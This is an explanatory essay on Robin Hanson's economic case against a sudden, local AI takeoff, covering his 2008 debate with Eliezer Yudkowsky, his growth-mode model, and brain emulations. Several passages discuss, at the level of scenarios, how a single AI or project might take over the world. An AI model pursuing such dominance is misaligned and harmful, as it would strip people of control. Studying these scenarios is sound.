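# Robin Hanson's dissent on AI takeoff and AI doom, and how the rationalists received it

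## Who Robin Hanson is and what the 2008 debate was about

Robin Hanson is an American economist at George Mason University. He has argued for many years that no single artificial intelligence is likely to outgrow the rest of the world overnight and take control of it. The best-known defender of the opposite view is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and the two debated the question at length in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. They disagreed about AI takeoff, the transition from machines that are useful tools to machines far more capable than people, including how long it would take and who would hold power at the end. "AI doom" refers to the fear that this transition will end in human extinction or something close to it.

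Readers of Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, the site that grew out of it, became the core of a community whose members call themselves rationalists and try to reason better by studying the errors human minds make. Much of the early worry about AI developed in this community. Hanson helped found Overcoming Bias but disagreed with the view of AI that came to prevail among the rationalists.

### The two men

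Hanson came to economics from physics and computing. George Mason University's faculty biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists master's degrees in physics and philosophy from the University of Chicago, nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, and a doctorate in social science from the California Institute of Technology. His programming work was in AI, according to a grant proposal on his behalf posted by the foundation Open Philanthropy.

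Hanson's main academic work has been on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay, say, one dollar if some event happens. If the contract sells for thirty cents, the traders collectively give the event roughly a 30% chance. Hanson has worked on the idea since 1988. He helped design an early market inside a company (1990), one of the first on the web (1994) and, from 2001 to 2003, the Policy Analysis Market for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In 2003 the press turned against that last project and senators denounced him. Hanson has written that the controversy tipped the decision to give him tenure in 2005, because his colleagues liked it. He also proposed "futarchy", a form of government that relies on prediction markets, and coined the phrase "the Great Filter" for whatever makes visible alien civilisations so rare. He was a research associate of Oxford's Future of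 Humanity Institute, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's centre for studying long-run risks to humanity, from late 2006 until it closed in 2024.

According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. Within about three years he had concluded that nobody knew how to give such a machine human values, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. MIRI now holds that extinction is the default outcome and that AI development should stop until someone has solved the problem.

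### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

LessWrong's *Overcoming Bias*, an index of the articles on the blog Overcoming Bias, dates the first posts to 20 November 2006. A notice from the same week, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), lists Hanson, Bostrom, Hal Finney, Peter McCluskey and Yudkowsky among the founders and places the blog under the Future of Humanity Institute. Its theme was how people can bring their beliefs closer to reality despite their tendency to be overconfident, to think wishfully, and to believe they have already corrected for this. A few dozen people wrote for it, but Overcoming Bias' *About* credits most of the posts to Hanson and Yudkowsky.

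According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky wrote about human error because he had decided that he would have to teach people to think more clearly before they could help him with AI. He had run a mailing list on advanced technology since around 2001 and had grown frustrated with how its members reasoned. His posts for Overcoming Bias became the raw material for LessWrong, a community site where anyone could contribute. LessWrong dates its founding to February 2009, while the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, puts it in early March. Overcoming Bias then became Hanson's personal blog, except for a period from 2012 to 2013 when Katja Grace, Rob Wiblin and Carl Shulman also wrote for it.

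The AI debate took place in the last months of the shared blog, in front of the audience that would soon follow Yudkowsky to LessWrong.

### The debate

In June 2008 Hanson published an article on how machine intelligence might change economic growth. Yudkowsky answered on 23 June with a post he called a "down payment" on his views, and Hanson replied the same day. Both were about to travel, and the debate did not resume in earnest until 12 November, when Hanson asked readers to imagine a venture capitalist reviewing the plan of a company called UberTool. The company would improve its own tools in private, using each tool to help improve the others, until it could burst out and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to give such a plan even a tiny chance. He published four posts in five days before Yudkowsky's first contribution of the autumn, on 18 November.

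That same day Hanson listed what he took to be common ground, and the list is longer than a newcomer might expect. As Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, have it, both men thought that:

- machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and deserved attention at once;
- it would more likely than not arrive within a century;
- programmers might write it by hand, or engineers might copy it from real human brains;
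- somebody should be working out how to make it "friendly".

(Yudkowsky uses that last word in a special sense: a friendly AI is one whose final goals are good for people, however powerful it is. He corrected Hanson for using it of an AI that merely fails to dominate.)

They differed modestly over which route would succeed first, with Hanson favouring the copying of brains and Yudkowsky the hand-written program. They disagreed much more about the chance that a single hand-written AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. In the reply that the book prints, Yudkowsky did not dispute the number and objected only to receiving credit for the idea, which he traced to the statistician I. J. Good. Both men were uncertain, but a one-in-ten chance that one machine ends up in charge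 of everything makes that machine's goals about the most important question there is, while Hanson's estimate leaves room for other worries.

The two mostly alternated posts, though one sometimes wrote several in a row, and they kept arguing in the comments. Carl Shulman wrote two guest posts on brain emulation, and argued in the comments that whoever first copied a human mind could make a vast, loyal workforce by copying a few trusted people. The economist James Miller wrote one guest post, *Billion Dollar Bots*. "Bots" was Hanson's word at the time for emulated people.

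Both debaters also thought their disagreement needed explaining. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two ideally rational people start from the same prior beliefs, and have common knowledge of each other's probability for some event, those probabilities must be equal. Hanson had published academic work on disagreement and Yudkowsky was teaching rationality to the blog's readers, so their continuing disagreement embarrassed them both. The last weeks of the debate include several posts on why they still disagreed, with titles such as *True Sources of Disagreement* and *The Mechanics of Disagreement*. The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström, in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013), thought that Yudkowsky in particular obsessed over the disagreement. Häggström doubted that Aumann's theorem settles much here, since it gives no reason why two people must start from the same prior.

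### The book

In 2013 MIRI gathered the posts into a free e-book, which Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan, also an economist, announced that September on the economics website Econlib (2013). The book has about 730 pages and 62 chapters, and most people now read this version. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, LessWrong's reference page on the debate (edited by Wei Dai, Paul Crowley and others), recommends it to newcomers over the original posts.

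The chapters are mostly in chronological order, but the two posts from June 2008 appear among those from November, where they fit the argument better. Of the 55 chapters in the debate itself, Hanson wrote 27, Yudkowsky 25 and the guests three. Based on the table of contents, Yudkowsky's chapters fill about 240 pages and Hanson's about 150, including comments, because Yudkowsky's posts tend to be long and to build on one another, while Hanson's are often a page or two. The rest of the book contains the transcript of a live debate from June 2011, two later posts by Hanson, a summary by Kaj Sotala, and Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which takes up roughly the last fifth of the volume. Although the book was published by the institute Yudkowsky had founded and ends with his report, Häggström found Sotala's summary fair and strongly recommended the whole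 book. He came away somewhat more persuaded by Yudkowsky.

### Four terms

*Foom* is a sudden, local takeoff in which one AI system becomes far more capable than everything else within hours or weeks. Hanson (2013) describes the usual scenario in *Foom Debate, Again*. A small project is running a cheap, low-ability program on a machine in a basement, unnoticed, and over a weekend the program becomes powerful enough to take over the world. The important word is "local", because the growth happens in one place and the rest of the world has no time to catch up.

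*Recursive self-improvement* is the process that is supposed to drive a foom. An AI improves the design of AI, so each improvement speeds up the next. Yudkowsky offered a simple illustration as a teenager in 1996. Suppose engineers need two years to double the speed of computers, and computers take over their job. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the researchers now think twice as fast, and the ones after that take six months, then three. The infinite series of doublings takes four years in total. By 2008 Yudkowsky had dropped this version and expected better software to matter more than faster chips. The example does illustrate the feedback loop, but Häggström, who used to explain the idea this way, came to regret it because intelligent listeners quickly find a hole in the example and think they have refuted the general claim.

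An *em*, short for brain emulation, is software made by scanning a particular human brain, and it behaves as that person would. If a firm scanned one good tax lawyer, it could run a thousand copies of her at once, or a single copy at many times her natural speed. Hanson later wrote a book about ems, *The Age of Em* (2016).

In a *multipolar* future, many AI systems and owners hold power and check one another. For example, ten companies in five countries might all field AI workers of about the same quality, with none able to dictate terms to the rest. The opposite is a "singleton", a world with one decision-maker at the top. Hanson's proposal to Open Philanthropy assumes a multipolar world, in which no single actor dominates the making or use of the software.

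### What Hanson does not say

Hanson expects machine intelligence to change things quickly, even though he argues against a fast local takeoff. In his June 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he starts from the jumps in economic growth that came with farming and industry and considers what another such jump would look like. Econlib (2008) quoted his estimates that growth would speed up between 60 and 250 times, and that a world economy that now doubles in about fifteen years would double in between a week and a month.

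The numbers are not quite consistent. Fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 it is about three weeks. Either way, the change is enormous. An economy that doubles every fifteen years grows by a little under 5% a year. One that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year, and one that doubles every month grows about four-thousandfold.

Hanson considered the projection tentative. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the historical pattern failed to continue, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half.

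Hanson denies that one project would keep the growth to itself. His 2008 post *Emulations Go Foom* describes a world of emulated workers. Dozens of groups race to build the first emulation, the leader is perhaps a year ahead of its rivals, and knowledge leaks between them. The winners become extremely rich, and a leading nation might come to dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. But nobody takes over, and the whole economy settles into a new and much faster rate of growth. Despite the post's title, this scenario is not a foom by the definition above.

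Caplan, a fellow economist, wrote in response to the e-book that he agreed superintelligence would come in a gradual and decentralised way if it came. He was surprised that Hanson accepted that superintelligence was plausible at all.

Three positions now divide the field. Hanson believes that machine intelligence will rapidly transform the world economy, with the gains and power spread over many competing projects. Yudkowsky believes that one AI could improve itself so far and so fast that it leaves all rivals behind, and that humanity would probably not survive unless someone had already worked out how to give it the right goals. A third group, mostly AI safety researchers, expects the transition to take years and be visible in the wider economy before any one system is dominant, but still fears that people could lose control of their machines.

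## Hanson's economic case against a sudden local takeoff

Hanson argues from the size of the world economy over the last two million years that growth can speed up enormously, because it has done so before. This record mostly bears on how fast the change would be. Whether one project could keep the gains to itself depends on how innovation works, and Hanson uses what economists know about innovation to argue that the next speed-up will lift many firms and countries together.

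### The growth record

A growth mode is a long period in which the world economy grows at a roughly steady rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) tried to describe all of economic history with a handful of these modes, each far faster than the one before. Others had drawn suggestive lines on population graphs, but as far as he knew, nobody had fitted a formal model.

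Nobody measured economic output in the Stone Age, so the data rely on population as a stand-in. It is a fair one because, for most of history, extra output fed more people and left the average person about as poor as before. The economic historian Brad De Long used this relationship to turn population estimates into estimates of world product. Hanson replaced the oldest figures in De Long's series with newer ones based on genetic evidence and ended up with 54 data points.

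Hanson says in his IEEE Spectrum article that the foraging population grew from about 10,000 protohumans to about 4 million people in two million years. That 400-fold increase is between eight and nine doublings, so each doubling took a little under a quarter of a million years on average.

To describe the whole series, Hanson combined several exponential curves. The simplest way is to add them up: the slow curve is the largest at first, and a faster one eventually overtakes it. He preferred a formula that lets a transition be either sharp or gradual. If *x* is the output of the old economy and *y* that of the new one, their combined output is

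(*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*)

When *a* is 1, this is ordinary addition. A large *a* makes the switch nearly instant, and an *a* close to zero makes it gradual. In the best fit, *a* was 2.4 for the change from foraging (Hanson's paper calls it "hunting") to farming, and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson's explanation was that farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labour, so farming replaced foraging, while farming and industry helped each other.

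| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 246-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144-fold |

The top row describes the growth of animal brains, which Hanson included as the growth process that came before humans. Fossils suggest that the largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years. The bottom row gives a doubling time of 6.3 years, although the world economy was doubling only about every fifteen years when he wrote. He thought the change to industry was so gradual that it was still going on, and that growth was heading towards the 6.3-year rate.

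### Extrapolating to the next mode

If another mode sped up growth by about as much as the earlier ones did, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. That range comes from dividing a doubling time of 6.3 years, or 329 weeks, by 246 and 144, the largest and smallest speed-ups in the table. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67-million-fold in a year if nothing stopped it.

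The 6.3-year figure may also explain why the speed-ups and the doubling times in his 2008 article don't match. If the starting doubling time is 6.3 years instead of fifteen, the same speed-ups shorten it to nine days and five and a half weeks, which is close to his range of a week to a month.

The paper is much vaguer about when this would happen. If the industrial mode lasted as many doublings of output as foraging or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Assuming sixteen doublings, as with animal brains, gives 2072, and another way of counting gives dates from 2067 to 2120. Hanson settled on "within the next century".

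### How much two or three transitions can show

Three numbers can easily fall close together by chance, so three speed-ups between 144 and 246 are weak evidence of a regularity. If the speed-ups are treated as random draws from a single bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a standard formula gives a 95% prediction range for the next doubling time of three days to eight weeks. If animal brains are excluded because they were not an economy, only two speed-ups remain, which are almost no help in predicting a third. The range then runs from fifty minutes to twelve years, and twelve years would be a slowdown from 6.3 years.

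The forecast also depends on the choice of curve. When Hanson used a sum of exponentials, he needed four of them, including an extra one with a 58-year doubling time to fit the slow start of the industrial era. The speed-ups then varied much more, and the predicted next doubling time was 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. This model fitted the data almost as well as the one he preferred, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%.

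Hanson also tested both models by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and using them to predict how much the world economy would grow by 2000. It actually grew 37-fold. The simple sum predicted 35-fold growth, while his preferred formula, which was behind the two-week estimate, predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it put the transition to industry around 2060. The preferred formula did give almost the same final doubling time, 6.4 years instead of 6.3, so he concluded that the growth rates were more reliable than the dates.

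Hanson's estimates changed while he worked on the paper. In June 1998, he gave the next doubling time as "between one month and four years" in a mailing-list message, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998). In the abstract of the December 2000 version, he wrote that the pattern only "weakly" suggests a doubling time measured in days. His series also relies on only two population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC. In one analysis, Open Philanthropy instead interprets the long record as growth that has sped up on average as the economy got bigger, which does not require separate modes.

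The paper supports the modest conclusion that growth has sped up by a factor of a hundred or more at least twice and could do so again. The two-week figure is one illustration of a possible speedup, and Hanson gave the pattern a substantial chance of breaking. Yudkowsky objected to using such trends at all, because they came from human minds running at human speed.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's LessWrong post *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, Hanson complained that his replies over the years had contained "a lot more than just projecting a new growth jump". Most of the rest of his argument concerns innovation.

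### Many small insights

A tractor has thousands of parts, and each may depend on dozens of technologies. Even a spectacular improvement to one part usually makes the tractor only slightly better, and further improvements to the same part help less and less. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson gives the example of a home computer. Its power per dollar doubles every couple of years, but someone using it to type letters barely notices.

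He adds that most of these small gains come from people who build and use things, and relatively few from research laboratories. The more people use something, the more it improves. The world economy has more parts and more users than anything else humans have made, so it should improve most smoothly. Hanson looked at world output between 1950 and 2003, a period that includes the spread of the computer, and found no short burst of growth that he could trace to a particular technology.

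Hanson's main example of a team that might have broken this pattern is Douglas Engelbart's. Engelbart argued in 1962 that people could use computers to build better tools, and then use those tools to build still better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals. He saw earlier than almost anyone what the most powerful invention of his century could do, and his skilled team was working on the kind of self-improving loop that is supposed to drive a foom. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he could have travelled forward in time to see modern software demonstrated. In the posts he and Yudkowsky collected, Hanson wrote that useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large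 community.

Yudkowsky agreed with much of this. He calculated that a team that produces only 1% of the progress it relies on gains just 0.5% from making itself 50% more productive. He thought an AI would be different because it could do far more of the work itself, including improving its own mind. Engelbart's failure, while good evidence about teams of people with better tools, is therefore weaker evidence about a machine that no longer needs the outside community.

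Hanson answers by distinguishing a mind's architecture, the general design that lets it learn and use what it knows, from its content, the knowledge and skill it has built up. One project could leap ahead if a single insight into architecture made everything else easy, but Hanson thinks insights that powerful are very rare. He also thinks an AI that could rewrite its own code would not necessarily know which changes would help. It might still have to find improvements one at a time, as human engineers do.

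Hanson read the great transitions of the past in a similar way. Yudkowsky had named writing and science among the inventions that changed how people think, and so sped up everything else. Hanson replied that writing could hardly have caused farming, since few people could write and their writing did not help farmers much. He thought farming came from a slow build-up of skill with plants and animals, until people knew enough to live in one place. He added that scientific thinking had appeared many times without setting off an industrial revolution. He guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which only a large and dense economy could support.

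In March 2023, in *AI Risk, Again*, Hanson allowed that the human, farming and industrial revolutions were each probably due to "a single underlying innovation". This is a little at odds with the account of gradual accumulation, although a long build-up could end in one decisive step. He pointed out that these were the three biggest innovations in human history, and that large parts of the world rose together each time.

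In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview by a group that studies AI forecasting, he gives other evidence that big insights are rare. He cites research on innovation, which finds that most innovations are small and a few are bigger. He also notes that no field looks especially lumpy when academic progress is measured by citations. But citations measure how much attention a paper gets from other researchers, and a method that doubled what machines could do might not get proportionately more attention.

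### Lumpy parts and smooth averages

Progress is lumpy when it comes in a few large jumps instead of many small steps. Hanson accepts that progress on a narrow problem is often lumpy, but in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) he argued that "lumpy local changes aggregate into smoother change over wider scopes". A breakthrough across all mental tasks would have to be even bigger than one across all of energy or all of transport, and he saw nothing like that in the history of innovation.

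The smoothing can be illustrated with 100 tasks, such as translating contracts, reading X-rays and scheduling taxis. Each year, each task has a one-in-ten chance of a breakthrough that raises its score by 10 points. Otherwise its score stays the same. Progress on any one task averages one point a year but is very lumpy, with no gain in most years and a 10-point gain in a few.

Suppose that a breakthrough in one of the 100 tasks does not affect the chance of a breakthrough in another. About ten tasks will jump in a typical year, so the average score across all 100 still rises by about one point. But the average's yearly gain varies less, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, compared with 3 for a single task. More than twenty tasks would jump in fewer than one year in a thousand. The average would therefore climb fairly steadily, even though individual tasks improve through sudden breakthroughs.

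Next, suppose a single general method improves every task. It still has a one-in-ten chance of arriving in any year, but when it does, all 100 scores jump by 10 points. The average is now as lumpy as the score on a single task, and adding more tasks would not smooth it.

Real tasks presumably fall somewhere in between. If every pair of tasks has a correlation of *r* between their yearly gains, and there are *n* tasks, the variance of the average is

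σ² × [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

where σ is the standard deviation for one task, here 3 points. With *r* at zero and 100 tasks, the standard deviation of the average is 0.3. With *r* at only 0.1 it is about 1, more than three times as large. Even with a million tasks it would stay at about 0.95, because averaging cannot remove variation that all the tasks share.

Critics attack the assumption that the tasks are independent. Yudkowsky argues that intelligence is a common cause of progress in everything else, and that human thought drove even the steady improvement of computer chips. Better minds would then speed up every field at once. The history of energy and transport is weaker evidence on this than Hanson suggests, because a better engine does not design better ships, houses and medicines.

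Part of Hanson's own case also relies on a common cause, an innovation that would affect nearly every task in the economy. In his IEEE Spectrum article, he argues that no improvement to a small sector could start a new growth mode, and that the best candidate is a machine that replaces human labour, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. (He expected brain emulations to be the first such machines.) This is consistent with his smoothing argument if the machines arrive in many small steps and many owners buy them, so that the economy speeds up without any one owner pulling far ahead. But the smoothing argument cannot establish this by itself, because the outcome also depends on how quickly rivals can get what the leader has.

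### Copying, shared standards and trade

Hanson approached this question by imagining several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone, and asking how far ahead the best firm would get. In November 2008 he listed fifteen factors that affect the size of that lead. It grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if earlier wins make later ones easier. It shrinks if firms buy parts from each other, leak information, or share standards, since a leaked idea is much more useful to a rival whose product works the same way.

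On this reasoning, AI designs should converge, because firms copy whatever works, and each new improvement is easier to copy as their systems become more alike. *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* describes a future in which many suppliers sell AI systems of similar ability at similar prices.

Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list of what makes a race unequal and added several more. He thought the most important was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further improvement. Hanson answered that he was not sure he understood the term and did not see why AIs would gain more from past success than human teams with good tools.

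History suggested to Hanson that being first has mattered less and less. The earliest form of life seems to have left no trace of any rivals, while the pioneers of farming and industry gained much less over their neighbours. In June 2008, in *Outside View of Singularity*, he offered three possible reasons. (An outside view forecasts a case from the record of similar past cases.)

- Economic doublings now take fewer human generations. At 25 years to a generation, one doubling took about 9,000 generations under foraging, 36 under farming and less than one under industry. Pioneers therefore have fewer generations in which to outgrow everyone else.
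- People have become better at sharing information, so a new idea can spread without its inventors' descendants replacing everyone else.
- Trading partners depend on each other, so they tend to rise together. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained a great deal relative to other regions.

Hanson warned that the argument from generations would be sensitive to changes in generation length. This is a serious weakness for software, because a program can copy itself in minutes, so thousands of "generations" could fit into a two-week doubling. He considered the trends towards sharing and interdependence more robust.

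A reader commenting on the post doubted that sharing would work the same way for AI. Farming methods and factory machines are hard to hide, but a company can keep its code on its own servers, where rivals would struggle to work out how it functions. Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart was happy to share the mouse with fellow scientists, but AI projects with different values might not want to cooperate. Both objections allow for some leakage, so the outcome depends on whether rivals can learn from a leader faster than the leader can improve.

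### How long the transition would take

That makes the length of the transition important to Hanson's case, and his estimates have varied. In the original growth paper, he sketched a transition in which output grows by a larger factor within six years of the first noticeable change than it had in the previous two million years. In *Outside View of Singularity* he wrote "a few years at most". The IEEE Spectrum article describes a transition as gradual as the Industrial Revolution. Within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth, the economy begins to double every year, and it might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

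By 2023, in *AI Risk, Again*, Hanson was writing of a "roughly decade duration predicted from prior trends". *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to that post, traces his extrapolation to the table in the growth paper.

A rough calculation shows where an estimate of about a decade could come from. The transition to industry took a few centuries, perhaps a third of the 900 years the farming economy took to double. A third of today's fifteen-year doubling time is five years, which is within a factor of two of Hanson's estimate. The transition to farming took a few thousand years, but that was only a little over 1% of the foragers' doubling time, and the same fraction of fifteen years is about ten weeks. Hanson acknowledged in 2008 that a transition like the one to farming would be more sudden, so his estimate of roughly a decade assumes that the next one will look more like the arrival of industry.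 Competitors would have many chances to copy a leader's improvements over ten years but very few in ten weeks.

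## Why Hanson expected brain emulations before AI

Hanson expected the next growth mode to begin with a machine that could replace human labour, and he thought the first such machine would probably be a copied brain. He set out the idea in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), calling the copies "uploads", and proposed the shorter word "ems" during the 2008 debate. Nine years of AI research had given him the impression that designing a mind from scratch might be one of the hardest problems people ever face. If so, computers could match the brain's raw power long before anyone knew how to program them to think.

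Copying a mind might be easier than designing one. Hanson compared it to "porting" software, or moving a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer can port an old payroll system without knowing how it calculates tax, as long as she understands the language it is written in. Similarly, engineers porting a brain would need to know how its cells behave, but not how those cells produce thought.

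### What an emulation needs

Hanson, in *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, a TED talk, named three technologies that all have to be good enough:

- a scan of an individual brain, detailed enough to show what type each cell is and which others it connects to;
- a computer model of every type of brain cell, covering how it responds to signals and how its internal state changes;
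- plenty of cheap, fast computers working in parallel.

A perfect scan would be useless without the cell models, since it would only be a wiring diagram for parts nobody understood. The models can be approximate, because brains tolerate small disturbances, and Hanson argued in 1994 that a copy could therefore behave like the original without reproducing every detail. He expected early attempts to go wrong, for example by mishandling the hormones that regulate emotion, and thought such copies would probably go mad.

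In his 2008 post *Setting the Stage*, Hanson compared how soon brain emulation and hand-written AI might arrive. He wrote that reasonable trend projections put emulation two to six decades away, and he accepted the view of most older researchers that hand-written AI was many decades off. He concluded, "I guess emulation will come first."

### An economy of copied workers

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson worked out what would follow if ems were the first cheap machines with human-level ability. His 1994 essay already contained the core of the argument, which starts with one worker.

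An investor might offer to lend an em who works as a contract lawyer the money for a computer to run a copy of her. The copy would start life in debt, but she would already have the training and could earn a lawyer's wages from her first day. If the lawyer does not mind whether more people like her exist, she might well agree, provided those wages would repay the loan, cover the copy's running costs and leave the copy with a life she considers worth living.

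The same offer then makes sense for more copies. Suppose, for illustration, that human lawyers earn $100,000 a year and an em lawyer costs $5,000 a year to run, including the loan. Each new copy is a good investment while the wage stays well above $5,000, so investors keep paying for copies until competition pushes the wage close to that level. Most lawyers might refuse to work on such terms, but copies of a few willing ones could fill the profession. Trades without a trained em would follow more slowly, as ems borrowed money to learn them.

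This process leads to clans, large groups of copies descended from one person. The first scan of a brain may be expensive, but each further copy is cheap, and the earliest ems would also have more experience and a reputation with employers. In 1994 Hanson thought that billions of copies of a few dozen people might do almost every job. In the later *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, an MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy interview about the book, he expected most ems to be copies of the best few hundred humans. They would typically run at a thousand times human speed, finishing an eight-hour shift in under half a minute. Most would be "spurs", short-lived copies that work for a few hours and then end or retire.

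Total output would soar even as wages fell. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, a contribution to a set of expert forecasts, Hanson explains the rise in output without using his growth curves. Within a few months, an ordinary factory produces goods worth as much as the factory cost. The economy cannot double that quickly today because factories cannot make workers, and people take decades to double in number. If factories could make workers too, the economy could double every few months.

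Humans would have to retire almost at once. As a group they would own much of the new economy and get richer, but anyone who owned nothing and lived on a wage would be in trouble. Hanson therefore told readers in 1994 to move their wealth into shares and property, and told politicians to tax ems instead of banning them. He opposed delaying ems because computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so ems would spread more suddenly when they arrived, and the first few people scanned would have an even bigger advantage.

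### Why he expected many competitors

Hanson brought a world of brain emulations, or ems, into the 2008 debate because he wrote that it was the AI scenario he understood best. Economists already study how people respond to wages, debts and rivals, and ems would be people. If ems arrived without putting one project in charge of the world, cheap machine intelligence would not always lead to a single ruler.

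Hanson expected teams to compete even before the first em existed. Exclusive rights to make ems for less than a human wage would be worth many trillions of dollars, so even a 1% chance of getting them is worth tens of billions. Once an attempt with those odds costs less than a billion, dozens of groups should try. He expected the winner to lead by only about a year, because he could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain. Making ems cheaper would then take thousands of small improvements, and no one team was likely to monopolise them.

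Carl Shulman thought that a workforce copied from a few loyal people would make a takeover easier. He thought a government could seize the leading project, test the copies exhaustively, and restore them from saved versions if their opinions began to drift. Hanson answered that firms would choose people for their sanity and earning power, and that copies would quarrel, as twins and ideologues do. He compared Shulman's comments to "crazy paranoid rants" and asked whether any social scientist found them remotely plausible. The economist James Miller replied that he found them plausible.

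Hanson's own derivation partly supports Shulman. If copies of a few hundred people do most of the world's work, whoever chooses those people has great influence over everything else. Hanson's reply is reasonable for profit-seeking firms, but Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave the technology to them.

Yudkowsky instead objected that ems were a kind of modified human, hard to improve and lacking the recursive self-improvement that made AI dangerous. To him, the scenario was just the present world running faster. Shulman added that a million fast ems could soon design a true AI. Hanson had accepted in 1994 that human-level AI would end the era of uploads, though he thought that era could still feel very long to fast minds. His scenario is therefore useful for understanding how cheap, skilled labour would spread through an economy, but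 much less so for understanding machines that can redesign themselves.

### Brain-inspired AI and the loss of human values

Emulation research might also lead to AI before it produces an em. Researchers have to build partial models of the brain before they can build a whole one. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an EA Forum post, argues that these partial models would give AI developers dangerous new capabilities. An AI built this way could use the brain's methods without having any particular person's character or values.

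Yudkowsky had raised a related objection to Hanson's expectation that engineers would cut the cost of running an em by several orders of magnitude without understanding how it worked. He argued that anyone who could do that without driving ems insane could also upgrade them. Hanson replied that the first emulations would probably contain far more detail than they needed, so the early savings would come from leaving some of it out. This explains how the cost could fall at first, but it doesn't show that partial models would be useless to AI developers. So far developers haven't needed such models, because today's language models use architectures quite unlike the brain's.

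Other critics worried about what would happen if Hanson's forecast came true. Hanson expected competition to change what ems want. Lenders would favour capable people willing to work for very little, so copies of those people would multiply fastest. Their descendants would give up "frills" that did not make them more productive, and would rarely raise children because copying a trained adult is cheaper. They might see losing a copy as similar to forgetting what happened at a party.

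Shulman called this an "apocalyptic competitive scenario" and thought a government might reasonably seize control to prevent it. Hanson defended it by arguing that highly copied ems would have chosen to have many poorer copies rather than one rich one, just as parents choose the expense of children. He also noted that selection would favour productive lives, which need not be the poorest possible. But the choice to make many copies is less reassuring if lenders have selected the people who make it for their willingness to accept hard terms. Hanson has since argued that an em world, though strange, would keep much more of what most people value than other kinds of AI might.

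### What reviewers thought of the book

Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan was willing to accept the technology for the sake of argument, but complained in Econlib (2016) that the reasoning built on it "simply isn't very rigorous". In a shorter piece there that month, he called Hanson a brilliant thinker and was glad he had written the book, but objected that Hanson assumes throughout, without saying so, that ems are as human as anyone else. Caplan thought an author who was truly undecided about that would have given about half the book to biological humans, whereas Hanson gave them roughly 2%. If ems turned out to have no experiences, the book would describe a huge economy with hardly anyone alive to benefit.

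A reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor questioned whether ems would stay as human as Hanson's book requires. Hanson allowed for fairly quick improvements, at most doubling an em's IQ, before further gains became hard. The reviewer found his reasons somewhat plausible but expected few sceptics to accept them. This limit matters because ems that could keep making themselves cleverer would bring back the feedback loop behind a foom.

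Scott Alexander, a prominent rationalist blogger, wrote in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) that Hanson had influenced his thinking more than almost anyone else. Hanson himself had put the odds that the book's forecast was completely accurate at less than one in a thousand, as Fitch reminded him in the interview *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*.

### Brain emulation in 2026

Brain emulation has advanced a good deal since 2008 but is still nowhere near emulating a human brain. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons, who helped write a long report on the field, describes a 2024 model based on the wiring of all 140,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley sent simulated sugar signals to its taste neurons, and the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model reproduced feeding and grooming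 but could not fly, learn or court a mate. The researchers had also silenced most of the simulated brain to stop it interfering.

Researchers at Fudan University in China ran a much larger simulation the same year, with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. It used 14,000 graphics processors, the chips that also run most AI, and simulated brain activity at 1/120th of natural speed. But the team had to guess most of the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. The scan was far too coarse to show individual cells, so the simulation did not reproduce any particular person's connections.

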